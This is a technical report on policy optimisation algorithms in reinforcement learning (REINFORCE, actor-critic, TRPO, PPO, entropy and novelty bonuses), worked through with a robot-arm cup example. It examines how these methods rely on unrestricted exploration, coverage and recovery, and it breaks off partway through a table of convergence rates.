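# Policy optimisation in reinforcement learning and its assumption of unrestricted exploration

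## How does a policy optimisation algorithm learn?

Policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. The agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy optimisation algorithm lets the agent act, works out which actions led to better scores than usual, and adjusts the numbers inside the network so that those actions become more likely. Researchers have used such algorithms to make simulated robots walk and to play Atari games, and AI companies use them to train language models.

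The agent finds better actions by trying them. Standard policy optimisation algorithms let it try any behaviour during learning, guided only by the score. This is the assumption of unrestricted exploration. It is harmless in a video game, where the agent can restart after losing a life, but it may be dangerous with a machine that can break things or hurt people. The algorithms need this much freedom because of the way they learn.

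### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot arm might have to lift a cup of water from a bench and set it down in a tray. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cup, and the amount of water in it. An action is what the arm does in one short time step, such as applying a set of torques with its motors. After each action, the arm arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. In this example, the reward is the share of the water still in the cup at the step when the cup reaches the tray, and 0 at every other step. A run is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one attempt.

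The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ (gamma) and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

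The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a run, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step before it: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a full cup yields a return of about 0.61 if it reaches the tray at step 50 and about 0.37 if it arrives at step 100. The arm therefore gets a higher return if it is quick as well as careful.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation is for a given policy π. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose the hand has reached the cup and can grip it from the side, which keeps all the water in (worth 1, ignoring discounting),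 or from the top, which spills half (worth 0.5). If the policy picks the side grip with probability 0.2, the value of the state is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The side grip then has an advantage of +0.4 and the top grip one of −0.1. Weighted by their probabilities, these advantages average to zero, as the advantages in any state do under the policy that defines them.

The last definition is the discounted distribution of visited states, which describes where the agent spends its time. It is d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), where the sum runs over all time steps t. If the run halted with probability 1 − γ at each step, d(s) would be the probability that the arm is in state s when it halts. d(s) is therefore large for states that the arm reaches early and often, and zero for states that it never reaches.

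### The policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and J(θ) the expected return. Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, contrast policy optimisation, which searches directly among policies by changing θ, with value-based methods such as value iteration. The simplest version takes small steps uphill, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where the gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the return rises fastest and α is a step size. One advantage, according to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, is that small changes in θ produce only small changes in the policy and in the states it visits. If an agent instead always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny change in an estimate can flip its behaviour.

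The policy gradient theorem gives the direction:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ ∇ log π(a|s) × A(s, a) ]

The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the change of parameters that most steeply raises the log-probability of action a in state s. The advantage A(s, a) sets the sign and size of that change, so actions that are better than average become more likely and the others less likely. E is an average over states drawn from d and actions drawn from π. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts the average per step into a total for the run; for γ = 0.99 it equals 100.

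The formula has no term for the effect of θ on d, even though a different grip changes which states the arm reaches later. Sutton and colleagues proved that the formula is correct without one. The advantage already includes what follows from an action under the present policy, and that is enough for an infinitesimal step.

### One choice between two grips

The agent has no access to the true average in the formula, so it has to estimate it. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms that do this from samples. The choice between the two grips illustrates how they work.

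Let the policy have a single parameter θ and pick the side grip with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is J = p × r(side) + (1 − p) × r(top), and its slope in θ is p(1 − p) × (r(side) − r(top)). That expression is of no direct use to an arm that tries one grip at a time, because it needs both rewards at once. The way round is an identity from calculus: the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p. Applied to both terms, it gives

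slope of J = p × [r(side) × slope of log p] + (1 − p) × [r(top) × slope of log(1 − p)]

This is an average over the actions that the arm really takes, so one attempt gives an unbiased estimate of it. The slope of log p is 1 − p and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p. With y = 1 for a side grip and y = 0 for a top grip, both cases fit into one update rule:

change in θ = α × r × (y − p)

Suppose p = 0.2 (θ is about −1.39) and α = 0.5. If the arm tries the side grip, it receives a reward of 1 and θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.40, which raises the probability of a side grip from 0.20 to 0.27. If it tries the top grip, θ falls by 0.05 and the probability of a side grip falls to 0.19.

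| Grip tried | Probability | Reward | Change in θ | Change in θ with a baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.2 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Top | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Average | | | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Four out of five updates move the policy in the wrong direction, but the average update still moves it toward higher expected reward. This average equals α times the true slope, 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, in line with Williams's theorem.

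### Learning without a model

For a task with many steps, the same trick works on the probability of a whole run, which is the probability of the starting state times π(a₀|s₀), times P(s₁|s₀, a₀), times π(a₁|s₁), and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero, which leaves the sum of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) along the run, multiplied by the return. The arm can therefore improve without a model of friction, the weight of the cup or how water sloshes. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) calls an approach model-free when it searches for the policy using data collected in interaction, without estimating a model of the environment.

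The same algebra limits what the agent can learn, because the estimate includes returns only from runs that took place. If the arm has never gripped the cup from the side, it has no record of what a side grip does, and the algorithm contains no physics from which to predict the result. A neural network may generalise from similar actions, but only a run that includes the side grip can correct its guess. In the example, the top grip lowered the probability of a side grip from 0.20 to 0.19 although the arm had learned nothing about side grips. If a side grip would knock over the glass next to the cup, the arm learns this by trying the grip and knocking the glass over.

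Policy gradient methods are also on-policy, which means they learn only from data that the current policy has produced. The theorem's average is over the states and actions of the current π, so once θ has changed, the old runs are samples from the wrong distribution. An algorithm can correct for part of the mismatch by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but the correction gets worse as the difference between the two policies grows. The agent therefore has to collect new data after every update or every few updates, which adds up to a lot of data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) ran a standard comparison on simulated robots with one million time steps of training on each task, and they chose those tasks because they needed little computation.

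A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the return before the update, so that r becomes r − b. It may depend on the state but not on the action taken. Because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can greatly reduce the noise. With b = 0.6, the value of the state, both grips in the table push θ upwards, and the standard deviation of the update falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The return minus the value is an estimate of the advantage, which is why the advantage appears in the theorem above.

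The value is unknown, so most modern algorithms learn to estimate it with a second network. In this arrangement, called actor-critic, the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of V. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) defines the critic as learning by temporal differences and the actor by stochastic gradient steps. A temporal difference is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. If the cup slips and the estimated value drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the difference is about −0.5, and the algorithm can attribute the drop to that step long before the run ends. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual choice in practice, adds up these differences over successive steps, giving later ones less weight. Sutton and colleagues thought a learned value function was essential for rapid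 learning and noted that REINFORCE is much slower without one.

### Limiting the size of an update

A gradient gives a direction and is reliable only for small steps. In supervised learning, a step that is too large does limited damage because the data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the new policy collects the next batch of data, so a robot arm that has learned a bad policy then collects bad runs. Schulman and colleagues found that taking repeated steps on the same data with the plain objective often led to "destructively large policy updates".

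It helps to measure a step by how much the behaviour changes rather than by how far θ moves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state, it is the average of log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) over actions drawn from the old policy π, where π′ is the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The lucky side grip above, which moved the probability from 0.20 to 0.27, gives a KL divergence of about 0.014.

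In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade proposed following the steepest direction with respect to the structure of the space of policies. This means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in each parameter alters the action probabilities. For the two grips, the matrix is the single number p(1 − p). Dividing the ordinary gradient by it leaves r(side) − r(top), so the natural gradient, unlike the ordinary one, does not shrink when the side grip is rare.

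Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, turns the measure into a limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from a surrogate for the true return, which scores the new policy with the old policy's advantages on the old policy's states. They proved that the true return is at least the surrogate minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε the largest absolute advantage. An algorithm that always maximises this lower bound can never make the policy worse, provided that it knows the advantages exactly. But for γ = 0.99 the constant C is 39,600 times ε, and the steps would be minute. TRPO therefore gives up the penalty, and part of the guarantee with it, and solves

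maximise E[ π′(a|s)/π(a|s) × A(s, a) ] subject to average KL divergence ≤ δ

The set of policies within the limit is the trust region. Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01. By an inequality that *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to TRPO, an update within this limit can shift at most about 7% of the probability in a state from some actions to others, on average over the states visited. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that bounding the policy update also bounds the change in the distribution of states. In the experiments, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to produce a hopping or walking gait that moved forward.

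Solving a constrained problem at every update is slow, a drawback that *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) stresses for large tasks. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, gets a similar effect from ordinary gradient steps, and according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) it has become one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. Write "ratio" for π′(a|s)/π(a|s). PPO maximises the average over the recorded steps of

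min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip cuts the ratio off at the two bounds and ε is now a small setting, typically 0.2. For the side grip, with its positive advantage, the objective grows until the probability has gone from 0.20 to 0.24 and is flat beyond that. For the top grip it stops growing once the probability has fallen from 0.80 to 0.64. The minimum keeps the full penalty in place whenever the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, so a mistaken step can always reverse. The clip removes the incentive to go further, but it does not forbid it, and the pull of other recorded steps can still carry a ratio past the bound.

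Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39. The gap is large, although the negative score comes from a very poor result on one task and the inventors ran the tests themselves. These scores measure only return. TRPO and PPO both limit how far the policy moves in one update, but neither limits the harm the policy may do, such as a robot arm breaking a cup. Limiting harm requires a second signal, which constrained methods add.

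In its usual actor-critic form, PPO repeats five steps:

1. Fix the current policy π, which at the outset is close to random.
2. Run π in the environment for a set number of time steps and record every state, action and reward. This is the step at which the agent acts in the world.
3. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action with the help of the critic.
4. Improve the clipped objective by gradient steps, going through the recorded data several times, and update the critic.
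5. Put the new policy in the place of π, discard the data and return to step 1.

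## Where does the exploration come from?

In PPO, the agent explores only by drawing each action at random from the current policy. None of the algorithm's five steps is for choosing what to try next. Other methods use a separate rule for exploration. Q-learning, for example, learns the action values Q(s, a), and its exploration rule sometimes picks an action other than the one with the highest value. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) contrast this with direct policy optimisation, which relies on the randomness of the policy it is optimising. The same parameters therefore determine both how well the agent performs and how widely it explores, so an update that changes one usually changes the other.

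### Softmax policies for discrete actions

When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the network usually gives each action a score θ(s, a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The rule for the two grips was a softmax in which θ stood for the difference between the two scores. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *Beyond Exact Gradients*, describe the softmax as a widely adopted scheme for problems with finitely many states and actions. Its attraction is that the probabilities sum to one whatever values the scores take, so gradient steps can move the scores freely.

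An exponential is never zero, so a softmax policy never rules out an action. Suppose the arm can either hold the cup or let go of it, and letting go has a score 5 below that of holding on. The arm still lets go about 7 times in 1,000 visits to that state. With a gap of 10, it lets go about once in 22,000 visits. Learning can make a harmful action rare, but a designer who wants to make it impossible has to remove it from the set of available actions.

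### Gaussian noise and a speed limit

A speed or a torque can take any value in a range, so the network cannot score each one. Instead, it outputs a mean μ(s), and the agent draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), Williams saw an advantage in separate parameters for the mean and standard deviation, because the policy can then learn both where to explore and how much. Some designers fix σ or lower it on a schedule, and others adjust it using the gradient.

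If a robot has a mean speed of 1.0 m/s and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, a building's speed limit of 1.5 m/s lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (The figures for this robot, here and later, were calculated for this report.) The robot exceeds the limit with probability 0.0062 at each step, or about 6 times in 1,000 steps. If nothing changed, it would exceed the limit about 6,200 times in a million steps. Halving the noise would put the limit 5 standard deviations above the mean and reduce the expected number to about 0.0003 in 1,000 steps.

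The smaller noise makes learning slower, because when the speed hardly varies, its effect on the reward is hard to distinguish from chance fluctuations. For a Gaussian policy, the slope of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², and the gradient estimate multiplies this by the reward. If the reward contains random noise with variance v that is independent of the action, that noise adds v/σ² to the variance of the estimate. Halving σ quadruples this contribution, so the robot needs four times as many steps to estimate the gradient equally well.

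In this example, 4,000 steps with the smaller noise exceed the limit only about 0.001 times on average, provided the mean stays at 1.0. But if faster driving earns more reward, the updates raise the mean, and once it reaches 1.4, the robot exceeds the limit in 16% of its steps even with the halved noise. Small noise keeps the agent close to its current behaviour, but the reward determines how that behaviour changes.

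### Noise on the parameters

If the agent draws new noise at every step, the machine it controls jerks. Amin and colleagues report that Wawrzynski, working with physical robots in 2015, observed that this jerking causes damage and proposed summing the noise over the last few steps so that successive disturbances are similar. The robots reached the same final performance with less stress on their joints, though they sometimes learned more slowly.

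A more thorough change is to disturb the policy's parameters instead of its actions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani et al., 2025) calls these approaches parameter-based and action-based exploration, respectively. In parameter-based exploration, the algorithm learns a probability distribution over parameter settings, called a hyperpolicy. It draws one setting, and the policy with that setting, which is often deterministic, acts for a whole run. The algorithm then adjusts the hyperpolicy to make settings with high returns more likely.

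Each run then tests one consistent way of behaving, and the return reflects the long-term effect of that behaviour. Random steps tend to cancel out and leave the agent near where it began. Amin and colleagues list several comparisons from 2010 to 2018 in which parameter noise did better than action noise, most of them on simulated robots. In one of the few that included both simulated and real control tasks, van Hoof and co-workers found that learning was fastest with a compromise between the two, in which the parameters drifted slowly during the run.

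Parameter noise changes how violations of the speed limit cluster. If the robot draws its speed once per run, with the same mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.2, the expected number of steps above 1.5 m/s is the same as with fresh noise at every step. But fresh noise takes the robot above the limit for a few isolated steps in practically every run of 1,000 steps, while parameter noise keeps it above the limit for the whole run in about 6 runs out of 1,000. Which is worse depends on whether a brief excess already does harm.

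### Noise added to deterministic policies

Some algorithms learn a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy doesn't explore on its own, so the designer has to add noise. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported that most applications used either independent Gaussian noise or Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which changes gradually from step to step. It called efficient exploration for deterministic policies an open problem.

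These algorithms are off-policy, meaning that they learn about one policy from data produced by another. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* points out the drawback that learning does not account for the reward lost to exploration. Suppose the robot's reward is its speed in m/s, minus 10 for any step above 1.5. An on-policy learner with σ fixed at 0.2 does best with a mean of about 1.01, because its returns include the penalties the noise causes. A deterministic off-policy learner estimates returns without the noise, so its best estimated return is just under 1.5, where the noise takes it over the limit in almost half of its training steps.

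Designers can also train with noise and switch it off for deployment. Montenegro and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this leads to the best deterministic policy even when the problem includes limits on expected cost. Removing the noise makes the finished policy more predictable, which matters for reliability and for tracing faults, but it would not have prevented the steps that the robot took above the limit while learning. They also discuss training without added noise and relying on randomness in the environment, which may be too weak for the agent to explore much.

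### Why learning reduces the randomness

Following the gradient tends to reduce exploration. In a single state, the expected reward is the average of the actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best action. A policy therefore maximises expected reward by putting all its probability on the best action, and gradient steps tend to move it in that direction. The gradient also shrinks Gaussian noise. For example, if the reward is minus the squared distance between the chosen speed and an ideal speed g, a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an expected reward of −(μ − g)² − σ². This rises as σ falls, even when μ is still far from g.

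The loss of randomness is harmless once the agent has found the best action, but it can happen before then. For the two grips, with p again the probability of a side grip, the slope of the expected reward falls from 0.08 at p = 0.2 to 0.005 at p = 0.01. The arm also gathers less data on side grips. At p = 0.01, it has a 37% chance of making 100 attempts without trying one.

Bad luck at the start pushes the policy toward top grips. Without a baseline, the arm makes only top grips in its first ten attempts about 15% of the time, and by then p has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14. A critic removes most of this effect, because once it has learned that a top grip is worth 0.5, another top grip doesn't change the policy.

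The result, which researchers call premature convergence, is that the policy becomes nearly deterministic around a poor action. Amin and colleagues trace the observation back to Williams and Peng in 1991. More recent theory has found causes other than unlucky samples. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem with a single situation in which gradient ascent on a softmax policy stays at least 0.9 below the best value for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), two cooperating agents converge to the worse of two joint policies when they start close enough to it, even though every state remains reachable from every other.

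*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the softmax, which can create flat regions and make convergence exponentially slow. It proposes replacing the softmax with related functions, for which the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. All of these results concern worst cases, so they show that an agent can get stuck, but not how often.

### The entropy bonus

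The usual countermeasure is to reward the agent for remaining random. The entropy of the policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum when all actions are equally likely. For the two grips it is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.50 at p = 0.2 and 0.06 at p = 0.01. The algorithm then maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ × ( rₜ + τ × H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

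where τ sets the weight of the bonus. At p = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the bonus nearly doubles the slope towards the side grip, from 0.0050 to 0.0095. Early algorithms added only the entropy in the current state to each update. The formula above also credits an action for leading to states where the agent can act more randomly later on, an idea that Amin and colleagues associate with Haarnoja and co-workers in 2017 and 2018.

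The bonus also changes which policy is best. With τ = 0.1, the best policy for the two grips chooses the side grip with probability 0.993, so it still spills half the water in 7 of every 1,000 attempts. With τ = 0.5, the probability is only 0.73. Ding and colleagues quote a general bound on the return lost to the bonus, τ × log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. For two actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.69, which is a weak guarantee when a full cup is worth at most 1. Designers can avoid a lasting loss by lowering τ towards zero during training.

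### Exploration or a smoother problem?

Ahmed and colleagues showed that an entropy bonus can help even when the agent doesn't need to explore. Their agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a smaller and a larger reward in two other corners. They calculated the exact gradient from the known rules of the grid, so the algorithm did not depend on samples. Without the bonus, about 25% of the random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward. None did when they added the bonus and lowered it during training.

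Ahmed and colleagues explained this improvement by the shape of the objective. Better data cannot explain it, because the algorithm already had the exact gradient. Without the bonus, the poor policy is in a flat region, and a valley of worse policies lies on the straight line between it and the good policy. Adding the bonus makes many directions from the poor policy lead uphill.

They then trained three simulated robots with Gaussian policies and set σ by hand. Since larger noise also makes the gradient estimate less variable, as the speed example showed, they used large batches to control for that effect. Two of the robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker, learned faster with more noise, and their final policies received 2 to 8 times as much reward as those trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate for σ = 1 was ten times the best one for σ = 0.1, which is consistent with more noise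 making the objective smoother. On the third robot, the half-cheetah, all noise levels ended at about the same reward.

The grid results are stronger evidence than the robot results, because a robot with more noise also visits more states, which makes it hard to separate smoothing from exploration. The robot results are also averages over only five runs, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that they could not support fine distinctions. I think smoothing is a real part of what the bonus does, and the size of the effect depends on the task.

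Later theory conditionally supports the smoothing account. Ding and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradients with an entropy bonus reach the best policy for the regularised objective even when the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. However, their proof assumes that runs may start in any state, which supplies the coverage that exploration would otherwise have to provide. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extended fast convergence to problems too large for a table of states.

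The bonus can also do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent first chooses between two states. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The actions lie between −1 and 1, and the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. With an entropy weight of 1, and ignoring discounting, the good state is worth 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad state is worth −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bonus therefore leads the agent to choose the bad state, and more training data cannot correct this.

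Soft actor-critic, a leading algorithm built on the entropy bonus, did converge to the bad state in this example, while PPO chose the good one. The weight of the bonus matters a great deal, since the ranking flips back when the weight drops below about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Under realistic dynamics, soft actor-critic always failed, while PPO could learn the task. The two algorithms differ in more than the bonus, so the comparison alone does not prove that the bonus caused the difference. Still, the mechanism is worrying for tasks where only a narrow set of actions avoids a crash, because randomness does the most harm there.

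*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that increasing entropy early in language-model training did not raise the level at which performance plateaued.

### How PPO's clipping can trap a policy

PPO can also lose good actions because its clip limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so a rare action can gain only in proportion to its current probability. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise an action's probability stops at 0.72 if it started at 0.6, and at 0.012 if it started at 0.01. At that rate, the rare action needs 22 updates to reach 0.5, and the agent has to try it during each one.

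Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, analysed a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In their simplified version of PPO, the agent tries one action per update. The probability of that action moves as far as the clip allows, and the other two probabilities each move half as far in the opposite direction.

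| Action tried | Probability | Change for the best action | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 1) | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| Second best (reward 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.036 |
| Worst (reward −50) | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| Average | | | −0.024 |

On average, the probability of the best action falls from 0.200 to 0.176 in the first update, and Wang and colleagues calculated that it is about 0.001 after six updates. A baseline would not help at first, because the disastrous third action pulls the starting policy's average reward down to −9.5, which gives the mediocre action a large positive advantage.

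They also ran the full algorithm ten times on this problem, from random starting policies, and ten times on a similar one with continuous actions. PPO got stuck on a mediocre action in three runs on the first problem and two on the second. The plain policy gradient found the best action, which suggests that the clip caused the failures. Ten runs per problem are too few to estimate how often PPO fails elsewhere.

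One remedy widens PPO's clipping range for rare actions while keeping the KL divergence within bounds. Under a KL limit of 0.01, an action with probability 0.01 could roughly triple in probability in one update, while one with probability 0.6 could grow by only about a ninth. The modified algorithm needed about three fifths as many steps as PPO to reach a set score on four of six simulated robot tasks. Widening the clipping range to 0.6 for all actions failed on most of the tasks.

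The clip can also make an agent slower to stop taking a harmful action. If each update lowers the action's probability by a fifth, an action that starts at 0.2 needs 24 updates to fall below 0.001. An agent that makes 100 attempts between updates tries the action about 100 times before then. Real updates can move the probability past the clip's limit, so it may fall faster.

### Bonuses for novelty

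Random noise does not depend on what the agent has already seen, which is a serious weakness when rewards are sparse. If an agent must make 20 correct choices between two actions before it receives any reward, a policy that picks at random succeeds about once in a million runs, and all other runs give a gradient of zero. *PC-PG* (2020) describes this as the vanishing gradient problem of policy gradient methods.

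A novelty bonus makes the agent seek out the unfamiliar on purpose. In a common form, the algorithm replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β/√N(s, a)

where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. After 100 tries the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first. In large problems the same state hardly ever recurs, so researchers estimate familiarity instead. *PC-PG* names three such methods: pseudocounts, which generalise the count to similar states; the errors of a learned model of the environment; and random network distillation, which measures how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed and random one.

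Directed exploration has an advantage and a drawback for safety. Amin and colleagues warn that purely random exploration may select the same unsafe actions repeatedly, whereas a count-based bonus shrinks with each repetition. But the bonus is largest for actions the agent has hardly tried, whether they are useful or dangerous. A robot arm that has never knocked over the glass next to the cup would earn a high bonus for doing so.

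## What does unrestricted exploration mean, and why do the guarantees need it?

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) write that work in deep reinforcement learning assumes agents are "free to explore any behavior" during learning, so long as this leads to better performance. They suggest this may be unacceptable for, say, an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory while people work nearby.

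The condition about performance restricts the agent less than it seems to. No standard algorithm checks whether an action will improve performance before the agent takes it. The arm picks its grip at random, and the reward is used only afterwards, to update the policy.

Even with exactly known advantages, a TRPO update is not certain to improve the policy. Achiam and colleagues proved that such an update can lower the expected return by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Trust region updates usually improve the policy in practice, but that does not constrain the individual trials.

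### Permission, coverage and recovery

"Unrestricted exploration" combines three assumptions that can fail separately. Permission means no behaviour is off limits during learning. Coverage means the states the agent visits in training include those a good policy would visit. Recovery means a bad trial does not end learning, because the agent can start again or find its way back.

The designer decides permission, whereas coverage depends on the data and recovery depends on the environment. An arm that is allowed to do anything but starts every run facing away from the bench may never reach the cup, so it can lack coverage despite having permission. An arm with only one cup is allowed to drop it, but lacks recovery because it cannot go on learning once the cup is broken. In a simulator that starts each run in a random position, the arm has all three.

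### Where permission enters the mathematics

Agarwal and colleagues state the agent's problem as

maximise V^π(ρ) over all policies π

where V^π(ρ) is the expected return of π from starting states drawn from the distribution ρ. The words "over all policies" grant permission, since they set no condition on what a policy does to earn its return. Achiam and colleagues contrast this with a constrained problem, in which the maximum runs only over policies whose expected cost stays within a limit. Cost is a second signal that counts harm separately from reward.

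In principle, an algorithm with a reliable model could test every policy in that model without letting the agent carry out the dangerous ones. On-policy methods such as PPO have no such model, so the agent must act in the world with every policy the search passes through. If the search is free to consider any policy, the agent must therefore be free to execute it.

The algorithm also learns about the consequences of an action only through the reward. Suppose the side grip knocks over a glass next to the cup in 3 out of 10 attempts, but the reward measures only the water left in the cup. The knocked-over glasses don't affect the update, so the side grip keeps its advantage of +0.4 and the algorithm makes it more likely.

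### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Permission alone does not ensure that the agent learns anything. To prove that policy gradients find the best policy, theorists also need coverage, and they measure it with a single number. Let d*(s) be the discounted distribution of states that the best policy visits, and let μ(s) be the probability that a training run starts in state s. The distribution mismatch coefficient is

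D = max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

Suppose the best policy spends 5% of its discounted time with the hand beside the cup, and 0.5% of training runs start there. The ratio for that state is 10, and D is the largest such ratio over all states. A small D means training often starts where the best policy goes.

Xiao (2022) points out in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that D is finite only if training can start in every state that the best policy visits. If training is equally likely to start in any state, D is at most the number of states, which can still be very large. An arm with six joints, each with 100 possible positions, has a trillion joint configurations, even before counting speeds or the cup.

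Ideally, runs would start from the distribution of states that the best policy visits in the long run, which gives D = 1. But a designer who knew that distribution would already know a great deal about the best policy.

### Gradient domination

The coefficient matters because of a result called gradient domination. The return is not a concave function of the policy, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a poor policy where the surface is flat. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if D is finite. For a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves,

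V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ D/(1 − γ) × G(π)

The left side is the shortfall, the gap between the current policy π's return and the best return V*(ρ). G(π) is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for a move from π to any other policy, when training starts from μ. If the gradient predicts no improvement in any direction, G(π) is zero and so is the shortfall.

The proof has three steps:

1. The shortfall equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average of advantages. The advantages are those of the current policy π, but the average is over the states and actions of the best policy. In each state, this average cannot exceed the advantage of the best available action.
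2. The gradient contains the same advantages, but it weights each state by how often π visits it. Replacing the best policy's weights with those of π costs a factor equal to the largest ratio between the two.
3. The first step of a run carries a share 1 − γ of the discounted weight, so π visits every state with a weight of at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The ratio is therefore at most D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, the factor in front of G(π) is 1,000. To guarantee a return within 1 of the best, when the maximum possible return is 100, the algorithm has to reduce G(π) to 0.001. With D = 10,000, it has to reduce G(π) to 0.000001.

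The argument also assumes that every combination of actions is allowed. G(π) includes the gain from switching to the best action in every state at once. If a limit on cost applies to the whole run, that combination may be forbidden even though each action would be acceptable alone. For example, if a robot may take only one risky short cut per run, G(π) can still include the gain from a second. G(π) may therefore be large even at the best allowed policy, so the algorithm cannot use the lemma to check whether it has finished.

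### What the convergence rates say

Agarwal and colleagues used gradient domination and related arguments to bound the number of updates that several algorithms need. In the table, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions, and the target is a return within ε of the best. All the results assume that the algorithm has access to the exact gradient.

| Algorithm | Updates needed |
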